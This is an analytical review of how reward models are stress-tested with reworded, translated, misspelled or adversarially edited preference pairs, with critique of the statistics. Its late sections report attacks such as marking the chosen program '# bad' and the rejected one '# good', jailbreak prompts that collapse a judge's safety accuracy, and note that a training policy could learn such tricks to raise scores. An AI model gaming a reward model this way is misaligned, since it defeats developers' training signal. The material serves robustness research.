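|---|---|---|
| Template-based | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and shark . |
| Naturalistic (swapped letters) | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphni and shark. |
| Naturalistic (speech and back) | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin in Shark. |
| Domain-specific (code) | `return values` | `return values # good` |

Several of these edits depend on the label, because the experimenter must know which answer was chosen before copying it into the prompt or marking it "bad". These edits are closer to deliberate traps than to ordinary noise, and a model that fails on them may still perform well with real users.

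However, none of the edits is tailored to a particular reward model. Wu and colleagues expect that edits found by searching for one model's weaknesses would degrade performance more. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting unstable preferences. This method also relies on edits that developers can simulate, and the paper leaves new families of edits to future work.

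### The ten edits in Reward Auditor

Zang and colleagues group their edits by who would plausibly cause the variation. Five edits reflect users' typing errors and odd habits by adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typos to the prompt. For example, "How do I make escargot?" becomes "How do I make escargot? @PIITyrDMES".

Well-trained language models rarely misspell words, but they do express the same content in different ways. The other five edits therefore change the answers:

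- replacing key words with synonyms
- expanding the answer into a longer, more detailed version
- presenting it in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold type
- translating it into another language
- translating it while also expanding and formatting it

In one example, an English sentence about the 189,819-letter chemical name of the protein titin becomes a Chinese sentence with the same content.

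A script can make all the prompt edits, and the results are easy to inspect. The answer edits require rewriting, usually by another language model, which may change more than the experimenter intended.

### Checking that an edit did what it should

Wu and colleagues require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and the edited text. To measure how alike the texts are, a text-similarity model turns each one into a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If an edit scores below 0.7, they generate another version. They drop the example after ten failures, which rarely happens.

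They apply this threshold only to back-translation, speech transcription and word deletion. For paraphrases, they rely on instructions to keep the meaning "completely" the same and on small manual checks. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee equivalence.

A similarity threshold catches edits that go off topic. It often misses small edits that change which answer is right, such as replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" or dropping a "not", because nearly all of the text still matches.

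In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used the language model Mistral 7B to rewrite a random 1% of the 160,800 pairs in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They told the model to change only vocabulary and grammar, and to keep the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence, including anything toxic. They also measured how similar the rewrites were to the originals, and most scores were close to 1.

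They then had a language model label the rewritten texts for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment. They focused their analysis on texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. This check measures quality directly, unlike a similarity score.

But the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are yes-or-no judgements, and an answer can become noticeably less helpful and still count as helpful. In the original dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's labels on these two qualities did not distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one in 73% of pairs, so for those pairs, unchanged labels can't show that the same answer is still better. The labels for sentiment and eloquence are even less reliable. When Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling with two other language models, agreement on these qualities was in some cases close to zero.

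The rewriting instructions also suggest that Mistral rewrote whole dialogues, including the user's prompt. If it rewrote the chosen and rejected dialogues separately, their prompts may now be worded differently. The part of the score that depends on the prompt would then no longer cancel in the margin.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase 200 chosen and 200 rejected answers with as little overlap in wording as possible. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found 39 valid. The other answered a prompt with a single correct response, such as the name of a country, which can't be reworded freely. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 paraphrases and flagged 9 as potentially invalid.

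This is reassuring, though less precise than it looks. One failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. The 9 flagged answers could also belong to 9 different pairs, or 4.5% of the 200. If confidence fell by 0.5 in each of those pairs and nowhere else, the mean drop would be about 0.02 even for a flawless reward model. That is small compared with a measured drop of 0.15, but it could account for most of a drop of 0.03.

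### Changes introduced by the editing model

The greatest threat to these tests is that the editing model improves, damages or restyles the text while making the requested edit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025), which uses rewritten answers as training data, calls it intractable to generate a text that differs from the original in only one attribute. It treats language-model rewrites as approximations in which other attributes may also change.

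Paraphrasing can change how much better one answer is than the other, because a model that fixes grammar and smooths out clumsy sentences helps a badly written answer more than a well-written one. If the rejected answer was the clumsy one, the gap in quality narrows, and a good reward model should become less confident in its preference. The experimenter would record this correct response as sensitivity to paraphrasing.

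Two of the examples that Zang and colleagues use to illustrate their edits contain larger changes. In one, about a month that begins on a Monday, the original answer counts 22 days forward and correctly concludes that the 23rd is a Tuesday. The expanded version counts 23 days, or three weeks and two days, and concludes that it is a Wednesday. If the original was the chosen answer, the edit made the chosen answer wrong.

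The other describes flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish. The original answer calls it a "roast beef dish" before explaining how to season the pork belly, and the version with synonyms leaves out the word "beef". If the answer was rejected because of that mistake, the edit has removed the reason for the label.

A third example is less serious. The combined edit to the titin sentence should produce expanded, structured Markdown in Chinese. The printed result has no Markdown structure, changes "over 3.5 hours" to about three and a half hours, and adds remarks on how rarely people use the word and how intricate the life sciences are.

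The three examples show that the edits are not reliably neutral, but they are too few to show how common such changes are in the full test set. The description of the edits mentions no similarity threshold or human review.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how much a single attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score. Comparing scores before and after a language model changes that attribute may not isolate its effect, because GPT-4o, their editing model, also corrects typing errors without being asked. They developed a way to cancel much of the editing model's influence.

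They tested an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Taken at face value, this 2-point rise means that the reward model penalizes an opening vowel, but the fixed errors could also explain it.

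The remedy is to rewrite again. GPT-4o changed the new version back so that it began with a vowel, and this third text also scored −5.6. The second and third texts have both been through the editing model and are both free of errors, so comparing them isolates the opening letter, which has no effect. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For an answer that starts without the attribute ($w = 0$), the two estimates of its effect are

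$$\text{single: } r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(y), \qquad \text{double: } r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double estimate is right on average under two main assumptions. First, the editing model's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that fixes typos when making a text more positive must be just as likely to fix them when making it more negative. Second, the unwanted changes must raise or lower the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute being studied. They describe these conditions as merely sufficient and say the proof is meant to show that the method works in some situations.

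The same idea can be adapted to preference pairs. To test Markdown formatting, an experimenter would have the editing model convert both answers to Markdown and then back to plain text. The experimenter would report the confidence drop as the reward model's confidence on the restored plain-text pair minus its confidence on the Markdown pair, rather than comparing the Markdown pair with the original. For translation, the restored pair is the one translated back into English.

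The proof also applies to the average change in margin, because a margin is one score minus another, but it doesn't apply exactly to confidence drops. The logistic function that converts margins to confidences is curved, so errors that cancel in the margins may not cancel in the confidences.

Some edits don't suit the method. Synonym replacement has no opposite, so a second rewrite would only produce another set of synonyms. Expansion has an opposite, shortening, but probably breaks the first assumption, because lengthening an answer can introduce new mistakes and shortening it tends to remove detail.

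Rewriting twice also can't correct a label that an edit has made wrong. If the first rewrite changes a correct answer from Tuesday to Wednesday and the second keeps Wednesday, the reward model may rightly have low confidence in both versions. The measured drop is then close to zero, even though the pair no longer tests whether the model prefers a correct answer. Evaluators therefore still need to check the edited text.

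### Do synonyms, translation and expansion preserve the ranking?

Zang and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of their answer edits. They write in one passage that confidence falls although "the semantic core of the response remains unchanged", but in the next they describe synonym replacement and translation as edits that "alter the semantic core of the response". These two edits caused the most widespread drops in their audit of 26 reward models on chat data. If the core is unchanged, the drops are evidence of a fault in the reward models, but if the edits alter it, some of the drops may be justified.

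Synonym replacement probably doesn't change which answer is better in most pairs. It is most likely to do so when the answers differ by a single fact or technical term, because the replaced word may be the one that distinguishes them.

An accurate translation of both answers keeps the more truthful one more truthful, so the ranking should usually stay the same, though the strength of the preference may change. Someone who asked a question in English and can't read Chinese has little reason to prefer either of two Chinese answers. Zang and colleagues tell the judges in their audit to ignore language, format and length, so it is fair to expect those judges' confidence to stay steady. Scalar models receive no such instructions. Their training data reflects what people liked, and people generally like to be answered in their own language.

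Expansion is the hardest edit to defend because it adds claims that nobody has checked and can remove the quality that made an answer better. For example, "Dolphin and shark." does exactly what the prompt asks, but a detailed, structured version might not. Expanding both answers doesn't solve this, because expansion harms a concise answer more than one that was already too long.

The most direct check is to show people the edited pair, without the original label, and ask which answer is better. If their choice differs from the original label, the experimenter should leave the pair out or relabel it. With several annotators per pair, the experimenter can also estimate how much the model's confidence should change. If 80% preferred the chosen answer before a translation and 70% prefer it afterwards, a calibrated model's confidence should fall by 0.10. If a model's confidence falls by 0.25 instead,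 the change in people's preferences doesn't explain the remaining 0.15.

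## Testing whether a drop in confidence is systematic

If a scalar reward model's confidence in a pair falls after the pair is edited, the fall is real for that pair, because the model hasn't changed. Other pairs may not show the same fall, though. A test set is a small sample of the prompts and answers a model could be given, and an average drop of 0.08 may be due to a few unusual examples in it.

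Zang and colleagues built Reward Auditor, a statistical procedure for testing whether a drop in confidence is systematic, meaning that it would probably recur in new pairs of the same kind. They call a reward model suitable for a perturbation if the perturbation doesn't lower its average confidence by more than a tolerable margin $m$.

### How Reward Auditor works

The procedure begins with the confidence in each pair before and after the edit. Suppose there are five pairs:

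| Pair | Before | After | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The mean drop $\bar{D}$ is 0.078, and the standard deviation of the drops, $s_D$, is about 0.068. Reward Auditor combines them into a paired effect size $\hat{e}$ and a $t$ statistic:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D} \approx 1.15, \qquad t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{N}} = \hat{e}\sqrt{N} \approx 2.58,$$

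where $N$ is the number of pairs. The effect size measures how large the average drop is compared with the variation between pairs. The $t$ statistic also grows with the number of pairs, so it measures the strength of the evidence.

Both use the drop within each pair, which removes the differences between easy and hard pairs. A test that treated the ten confidences as two unrelated groups would give a $t$ of only 1.06.

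Next, we find how often chance alone would produce a $t$ this large. If the edit has no systematic effect, the labels "before" and "after" are interchangeable. Swapping them in one pair reverses the sign of that pair's drop, so each drop is equally likely to be positive or negative. Five drops have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns.

Changing the signs of the drops doesn't change the sum of their squares, so a pattern with a higher total always has a higher $t$, and we can compare totals instead. The observed total is 0.39. The only higher total is 0.43, when every drop is positive, and the next total below 0.39 is 0.33. So 2 of the 32 patterns have a total of at least 0.39, and the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the edit has no systematic effect, is 2/32 = 0.0625.

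This result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the effect size is large. With only five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, which occurs only when confidence falls in all five. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least seven pairs, and one below 0.001 requires at least ten.

With a hundred pairs there are far too many patterns to list, so Reward Auditor draws $B$ of them at random and counts the number $c$ whose $t$ is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is then

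$$\hat{p} = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

The model fails the audit only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter:

$$\hat{p} < \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{e} > m,$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance threshold. The model in the example passes, because its p-value is above 0.05.

### Why the formula adds one

Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using the obvious estimate $c/B$ as the p-value usually produces too many false positives, even though the estimate is right on average. If the edit has no effect, the observed $t$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values (itself and the $B$ random ones), so the probability that at most $c$ random values reach it is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. With $B = 100$ and a threshold of 0.05, using $c/B$ would produce false positives 5.9% of the time instead of 5%.

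The difference matters more when there are many tests, because $c/B$ can equal zero, which counts as significant under any correction. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 would have a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. Zang and colleagues tested 26 models with ten edits on five datasets, for a total of 1,300 tests. With 1,000 sign patterns per test, they could expect one or two p-values of zero by chance.

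*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the drawn patterns all differ from one another and from the original. This result also covers the five-pair example, where using each of the other 31 patterns once gives $c = 1$ and $B = 31$, and so 2/32 again. Random draws can repeat a pattern, which makes the formula slightly too cautious, but with a hundred pairs, repeats are so rare that the error is negligible.

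The sign flips require a slightly stronger assumption than Zang and colleagues' null hypothesis, which is that confidence has the same distribution before and after the edit. Suppose an edit lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 in a third of all pairs, lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 in another third, and raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 in the rest. The distribution is unchanged and the mean drop is zero, but confidence falls in two thirds of pairs. In 13% of samples of five pairs, confidence would fall in every pair, giving a p-value of 0.031. The problem shrinks in larger samples, where the rarer but larger rises show up in the average.

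### Testing many edits at once

An experimenter who tests ten harmless edits at a significance threshold of 0.05 has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Zang and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For $L$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the p-values are no greater than $\alpha k/L$, and counts those results as significant. Suppose the five edits to answers have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.035, and the five edits to prompts have p-values of 0.20 or more. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the cutoff for $k = 4$ is 0.020, and four p-values meet it. The cutoff for $k = 5$ is 0.025, and the fifth p-value is above it, so four drops are significant. Without any correction, five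 would be. The Bonferroni method is stricter. It uses a cutoff of 0.005 for every test, and only one drop would be significant.

Zang and colleagues use a group-aware version, because they expect real effects to be more common in some groups of edits than in others. Each test $i$ has a weight $w_i$, the estimated probability that its edit has no effect, and the cutoff becomes

$$p_i \le \frac{\alpha k}{L\,w_i}.$$

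If answer edits have a weight of 0.5 and prompt edits a weight of 1, the cutoff for answer edits at $k = 5$ rises from 0.025 to 0.05, and all five answer edits become significant.

The weights are hard to estimate from so few tests. Li and Barber (2016) analyse the same rule in *Multiple testing with the structure adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg algorithm* and describe one way to estimate them. Edits with no effect have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5. The weight is the number of the group's p-values that are above 0.5, divided by half the size of the group. For a group of five, one p-value above 0.5 gives a weight of 0.4 and two give 0.8. A single p-value moving from 0.49 to 0.51 can therefore halve the group's cutoff.

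The guarantees are also weak for ten tests. For independent tests in two groups of five, with weights between 0.5 and 1 estimated in this way, Li and Barber's formula limits the false discovery rate to about 9.5%, rather than the intended 5%. The ten tests in an audit aren't independent, since they all start from the same original confidences. Zang and colleagues rely on a second theorem by Li and Barber that allows for some dependence. But for ten tests at $\alpha = 0.05$, its upper limit on the false discovery rate is at least 1.2 even if every other term takes its most favourable value, which guarantees nothing because a rate can't exceed 1.

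The plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is safer than the versions with estimated weights. Li and Barber note that it still controls the false discovery rate under some forms of positive dependence, whereas the weighted versions can fail to control it when most of the tests share a strong dependence.

### Would an ordinary t-test do?

An ordinary paired $t$-test uses the same $t$ statistic but computes the p-value with a standard formula instead of by flipping signs. Zang and colleagues reject this test for two reasons.

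The first is that the formula assumes normally distributed drops. They checked this with D'Agostino's test, which looks for lopsided distributions and for tails that are too heavy or too light. It rejected normality in about 70% of the 260 combinations of model and edit on chat data. (The printed results contain at least one apparent copying error, since two unrelated models, ArmoRM and Qwen3-8B, have identical values for four of the ten edits.)

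Non-normal drops are weaker evidence against the $t$-test than they seem. The test works well if the *mean* drop is approximately normal, and averaging over many pairs tends to make it so even when the individual drops are not. The reported changes in accuracy on the chat data come in steps of 1/129, so the data appears to contain 129 pairs, which is usually enough unless a few pairs dominate the average.

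Their second reason is a comparison with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the drops with their ranks by size and doesn't assume normality. For each edit, they ranked the models by p-value under each test and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation between the sign-flip test and the Wilcoxon test was above 0.85 for all ten edits. The correlation between the $t$-test and the Wilcoxon test was at most 0.71, and it was −0.02 for the edit that combines translation with expansion and formatting.

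These figures are hard to reconcile. The sign-flip test and the $t$-test start from the same statistic and should give almost the same p-value with this many pairs, so if one agrees closely with the Wilcoxon test, the other should too. A possible explanation is that the $t$-test was two-sided, the default in much statistical software, while the sign-flip test was one-sided. A $t$ of −2, which means that confidence rose, has a one-sided p-value of 0.976 but a two-sided one of 0.048, so the two tests could produce very different rankings.

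Readers can check the published chat results by calculating one-sided $t$-tests from the reported effect sizes, since $t = \hat{e}\sqrt{N}$, and applying the plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each model's ten edits. With 129 pairs, this agrees with Zang and colleagues on significance in 255 of the 260 cases, two of them by a very narrow margin. The five exceptions are all for Qwen3-8B. One is an effect size of 0.109, which Zang and colleagues mark as significant although its p-value should be about 0.11. On this data, the sign flips and group weights seem to have made little difference.

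Zang and colleagues also report that their results barely depend on the choice of test statistic, with correlations of at least 0.95 between p-values based on the mean, the $t$ statistic and a trimmed mean. For the mean and the $t$ statistic, this agreement is mathematically guaranteed because both rank the sign patterns in the same order, as the five-pair example showed, and so give identical p-values whenever they use the same patterns.

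The sign-flip test is still the better default, because it takes little computation and is more trustworthy when only a few pairs matter. On the five-pair example, the $t$-test gives a p-value of 0.031, which would count as significant, while the sign-flip test gives an exact value of 0.0625. The same problem can occur with large test sets. If confidence falls by 0.5 in 5 of 129 pairs and doesn't change in the others, the $t$-test gives 0.012 and the sign-flip test 0.031.

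### Effect size and tolerance

The paired effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so it doesn't measure how far confidence falls. If one model's drops average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size is 2. If another model's drops average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is also 2, although the average drop is 20 times as large. A drop of exactly 0.01 in every pair would have an infinite effect size because the standard deviation would be zero.

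Conversely, a few severe failures can produce a small effect size because they increase the standard deviation. In the example where confidence falls by 0.5 in 5 of 129 pairs, the effect size is only 0.2. Developers might care far more about those five pairs than about a drop of 0.01 in every pair.

This also makes the tolerance inconsistent. In Zang and colleagues' definition of suitability, $m$ is the largest acceptable fall in average confidence, which is a difference between probabilities. But their decision rule compares $m$ with the effect size, which is a ratio. Suppose $m = 0.05$ and a model's confidence falls by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The model is suitable by the definition, but its effect size is 0.5, so with enough pairs it fails the audit.

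The mismatch nearly always makes the rule stricter than the definition. Confidence drops lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most about 1, and dividing a positive mean drop by it almost always gives a larger number. A model can therefore meet the definition and still fail the rule, but a mean drop that exceeds $m$ in probability will almost always exceed $m$ as an effect size too.

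Zang and colleagues give no value for the tolerance $m$ in their audits and count a drop as significant degradation if its p-value is below 0.05. With 129 pairs, a drop needs an effect size of about 0.146 to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05, so any $m$ below that would not change which drops count.

A larger $m$ would matter, but the rule would still not test whether the true effect exceeds $m$. The p-value is evidence only that the drop is above zero, and $\hat{e}$ is an estimate with its own error. With 129 pairs, an estimate of 0.21 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.17. That estimate would exceed a tolerance of 0.2, although the true effect could easily be 0.1.

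The simplest remedy is to state the tolerance in units of probability and compare the mean drop with it. The effect size can still help with planning, because it determines how many pairs an experimenter needs to detect a drop.

### Changes the test misses

Reward Auditor tests the average signed drop in confidence, so a model passes if large rises and falls cancel out, even though its preferences depend on something that shouldn't matter. Reporting the share of pairs whose confidence changes by more than, say, 0.1 in either direction would reveal this dependence.

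The test is also one-sided, so it never flags a rise in confidence, however large. Zang and colleagues argue that this suits their goal of finding vulnerabilities, because an edit that raises confidence, like an edit with no effect, presents no risk to mitigate.

Testing only for drops in confidence is reasonable if the concern is just that a particular edit will make the model worse. It is a less convincing test of whether the model is reliable, because the direction of a change depends on which version of the text counts as the original. On safety pairs in which the better answer is a refusal, ArmoRM had an effect size of −1.887 when the answers were rewritten in Markdown. The audit did not flag this result because confidence rose. If the test set had started with the Markdown answers and the edit had produced the plain ones, the same scores would have given an effect size of +1.887, one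 of the largest in the study.

A two-sided test would flag both drops and rises in confidence. It counts the sign patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean, whether positive or negative. In the five-pair example, two more patterns qualify, so the p-value doubles to 0.125.

### Testing for stability

In the five-pair example, the model's confidence fell by 0.078 on average, but the model still passes the audit because five pairs are too few to rule out chance. A developer who wanted a good result could exploit this by testing on very little data.

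Zang and colleagues describe their approach as significance testing in the tradition of the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which the null hypothesis and its alternative need not cover every possibility. That is a fair defence of the hypotheses they chose. But in that tradition, a high p-value means only that the evidence against the null hypothesis is weak, not that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't show that a model is suitable.

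To show stability, the experimenter has to assume that the drop is at least as large as a chosen tolerance and look for evidence that it is smaller. This is called a non-inferiority test. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide whether an image or text classifier will work on a new user's data. The method estimates the probability that each prediction is correct, then compares the average estimate on the new data with the average on the original test data. The tolerance is a fall in accuracy, such as three percentage points, and the verdict is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". A user who supplies too little data therefore tends to get an inconclusive result.

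Zang and colleagues cite this work and base one of their diagrams on it, but their test keeps "no change" as the starting assumption. Adapting the non-inferiority test to confidence drops is simple. The experimenter calculates an upper limit for the true mean drop,

$$\bar{D} + t_{0.95}\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $t_{0.95}$ is the value that a $t$ statistic stays below 95% of the time by chance (about 1.66 for 129 pairs). If this limit is below the tolerance, the model is stable enough. The table applies both methods to four cases, with a tolerance of 0.05.

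| Pairs | Mean drop | Effect size | p-value | Upper limit | Reward Auditor | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 0.142 | Passes | Inconclusive |
| 129 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.025 | Passes | Stable |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.50 | < 0.001 | 0.012 | Fails | Stable |
| 129 | 0.100 | 0.50 | < 0.001 | 0.129 | Fails | Inconclusive |

The first two models pass Reward Auditor, but only the second model's result is evidence of stability. The third fails because its drop is consistent, even though the drop is tiny. In the last case, the corresponding lower limit is 0.071, so the experimenter can also conclude that the drop exceeds the tolerance.

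The upper limit relies on the same approximation as the $t$-test. For a small or lopsided sample, the experimenter can instead subtract 0.05 from every drop and use a sign-flip test to check whether the results are systematically below zero. This test assumes that the drops are spread symmetrically around their mean.

An equivalence test limits rises as well as drops. It requires evidence that the mean change is between −0.05 and 0.05, so ArmoRM would not have passed it on the Markdown edit. Opposite changes can still cancel out in the mean, so the share of pairs with large changes remains worth reporting.

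If the drops have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the true mean drop is zero, a non-inferiority test needs about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the mean drop is below a tolerance of 0.05. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 quadruples the number of pairs to about 400. The experimenter should choose the tolerance before scoring the edited pairs, since almost any model can pass if the tolerance is set afterwards. If the edit also weakens people's preferences, some fall in confidence is justified, and the experimenter should add that amount to the tolerance.

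## What audits of existing reward models have found

Most published reward models favor the better answer by a smaller margin when someone rewords or translates both answers. The size of the drop depends on the subject and on the benchmark that supplied the pairs.

The main evidence on confidence comes from Zang and colleagues, who audited 21 scalar models, three judges and two DPO models. They took their pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. The better answer complies with the request in one part of the safety section and refuses it in the other.

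### Chat

On chat pairs, 22 of the 26 models had a significant drop in confidence for at least one of the ten edits. Fifteen of them had significant drops for both prompt edits and answer edits, and the other seven only for answer edits. (The figure in the paper's text for models that failed on both is 21, which doesn't match its table of results.) The four models with no significant drop were Starling-RM-34B, Tulu-2-DPO-13B and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

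| Edit | Models with a significant drop | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks | 2 | 0.04 |
| Prompt: spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.03 |
| Prompt: random username | 12 | 0.15 |
| Prompt: random web link | 13 | 0.17 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 | 0.14 |
| Answers: expansion | 4 | 0.03 |
| Answers: Markdown | 9 | 0.10 |
| Answers: synonyms | 20 | 0.24 |
| Answers: translation | 22 | 0.38 |
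| Answers: translation, expansion and Markdown | 11 | 0.15 |

Edits to answers had a mean effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for edits to prompts. Zang and colleagues conclude that changes in the style of answers are the greater risk, but synonyms and translation account for the whole difference. The other three answer edits had a mean effect size of 0.09 and caused significant drops about as often as prompt edits (31% of tests against 32%). Adding a meaningless link after the prompt lowered confidence in more models than rewriting both answers in Markdown did.

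Even translation had only a modest effect size, 0.38. If the changes in confidence were normally distributed, confidence would have fallen in about 65% of pairs for translation and about 59% for synonyms, and risen in the rest. The published results don't include the average drop, so a typical fall could be 0.02 or 0.2.

Zang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on matching words rather than on meaning. That would explain the synonym result, but it is harder to explain the result for the combined edit, which translates, expands and restructures the answers. For 20 of the 26 models, the effect size was smaller for this edit than for translation alone. Perhaps the longer answers give the reward models more information, or perhaps the editing model changed the difference in quality between the two answers.

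### Mathematics, code and safety

The results differ sharply between subjects. The numbers of pairs below are inferred from the steps in which reported accuracy changes.

| Subject | Pairs | Models with a significant drop | Share of the 260 tests with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 22 | 41% |
| Code | 228 | 8 | 6% |
| Mathematics | 529 | 10 | 11% |
| Safety, complying is better | 157 | 21 | 43% |
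| Safety, refusing is better | 284 | 19 | 35% |

Zang and colleagues interpret this to mean that reward models are robust in objective subjects and brittle in subjective ones. Sample size can't explain the difference, because the test can detect drops about half as large, relative to their spread, with 529 pairs as with 129.

But a model can be steady without being good. One that can't distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one will pass, because its confidence will be near 0.5 both before and after the edit.

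A second set of mathematics pairs, from RewardBench 2, also casts doubt on the contrast. On these pairs, 21 of the 26 models had at least one significant drop. Edits to answers caused significant drops in 64% of tests, compared with 7% on the RM-Bench mathematics pairs. Zang and colleagues say that both benchmarks confirm "the general robustness" of reward models in mathematics, but this seems wrong for RewardBench 2.

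Eight of ArmoRM's ten effect sizes are identical to three decimal places on both mathematics benchmarks, almost certainly because someone copied a row. Excluding ArmoRM, 20 of the remaining 25 models still have a significant drop on RewardBench 2.

The results for chat also depend on the benchmark. Expanding the answers caused significant drops in 4 models on RM-Bench and in 20 on the chat pairs from the original RewardBench. The mean effect size was 0.03 on RM-Bench and 0.39 on the RewardBench pairs. Some of the extra drops may be justified, because expansion could fix weak rejected answers and the RewardBench pairs may contain more of them. Nobody seems to have checked this by asking people to compare the expanded answers.

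The RM-Bench mathematics and code pairs produced few drops, but this may not hold for mathematics and code in general.

### Models whose confidence rises

Some edits make models more confident in the better answer. On the RM-Bench chat pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had effect sizes of −0.489 for Markdown and −0.382 for expansion, where negative values mean higher confidence. Confidence rises much more on safety pairs, but those rises come with drops elsewhere.

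FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a scalar model, had significant drops for eight of the ten edits when complying was the better answer, and for none when refusing was better. Adding a random username to the prompt had an effect size of 0.871 when complying was better and −0.892 when refusing was better. The simplest explanation is that the username raised this model's scores for refusals relative to compliant answers, whether or not refusing was right.

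The three InternLM2 reward models showed the opposite pattern. None had a significant drop on pairs where complying was better, but each had nine or ten on pairs where refusing was better. For the 20-billion-parameter version, putting quotation marks around the prompt had an effect size of −1.003 on the first group of pairs and 0.536 on the second, so the quotation marks apparently moved the model towards compliance.

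The test flags only falls in confidence, so an auditor who tested FsfairX only on requests that it should refuse would have found nothing wrong. On safety data, rises are as informative as falls, because a large rise in one group of pairs is a reason to look for a matching fall in the other.

### Accuracy losses in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy instead of confidence. They tested ten models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were judges with 8 or 70 billion. The losses below are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

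| Edit | Mean loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| One word deleted from each text | 2 | −1 to 4 |
| Typing errors from nearby keys | 5 | −6 to 17 |
| Mathematical answer formats swapped | 10 | −1 to 23 |
| Chosen answer copied before the prompt | 17 | 3 to 43 |
| Prompt in a two-place cipher | 26 | 7 to 73 |
| "# bad" added to both programs | 2 | −22 to 20 |
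| Other program appended to each program | 48 | 17 to 78 |
| "# bad" added to the chosen program, "# good" to the rejected one | 59 | 35 to 86 |

The largest losses in accuracy come from edits that use the preference label to mislead the model. Adding the comment "# bad" to both programs barely changed accuracy on average. But when the chosen program was marked "# bad" and the rejected one "# good", one model ranked only 10% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Real users are unlikely to write such comments, but a policy in training might well learn to if they raise its scores.

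Ordinary paraphrasing also lowered accuracy, by between 8 and 16 points for most of the models. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a human reader would hardly notice, lowered it by between 20 and 39 points and left most models not far above chance.

In the best-known result, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from above 95% to 73% when the chosen and rejected answers to mathematical problems swapped formats. The changes for the other nine models ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 19. The swap also tended to lower the scores of chosen answers and raise those of rejected ones, which is good evidence that the models had learned to favour the format itself.

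Wu and colleagues also report that the most accurate scalar model on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. A tiny change could cause this, because the top four scalar models were within about one point of each other on the full benchmark. Larger changes are more informative, such as those in two models from the GRM family. Both started at 92%, but with the prompt in the two-place cipher, the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 66% and the 8-billion-parameter one to 19%.

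Jailbreak prompts had equally uneven effects. One reduced a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety pairs from 91% to 8%, while another made seven of the ten models slightly more accurate.

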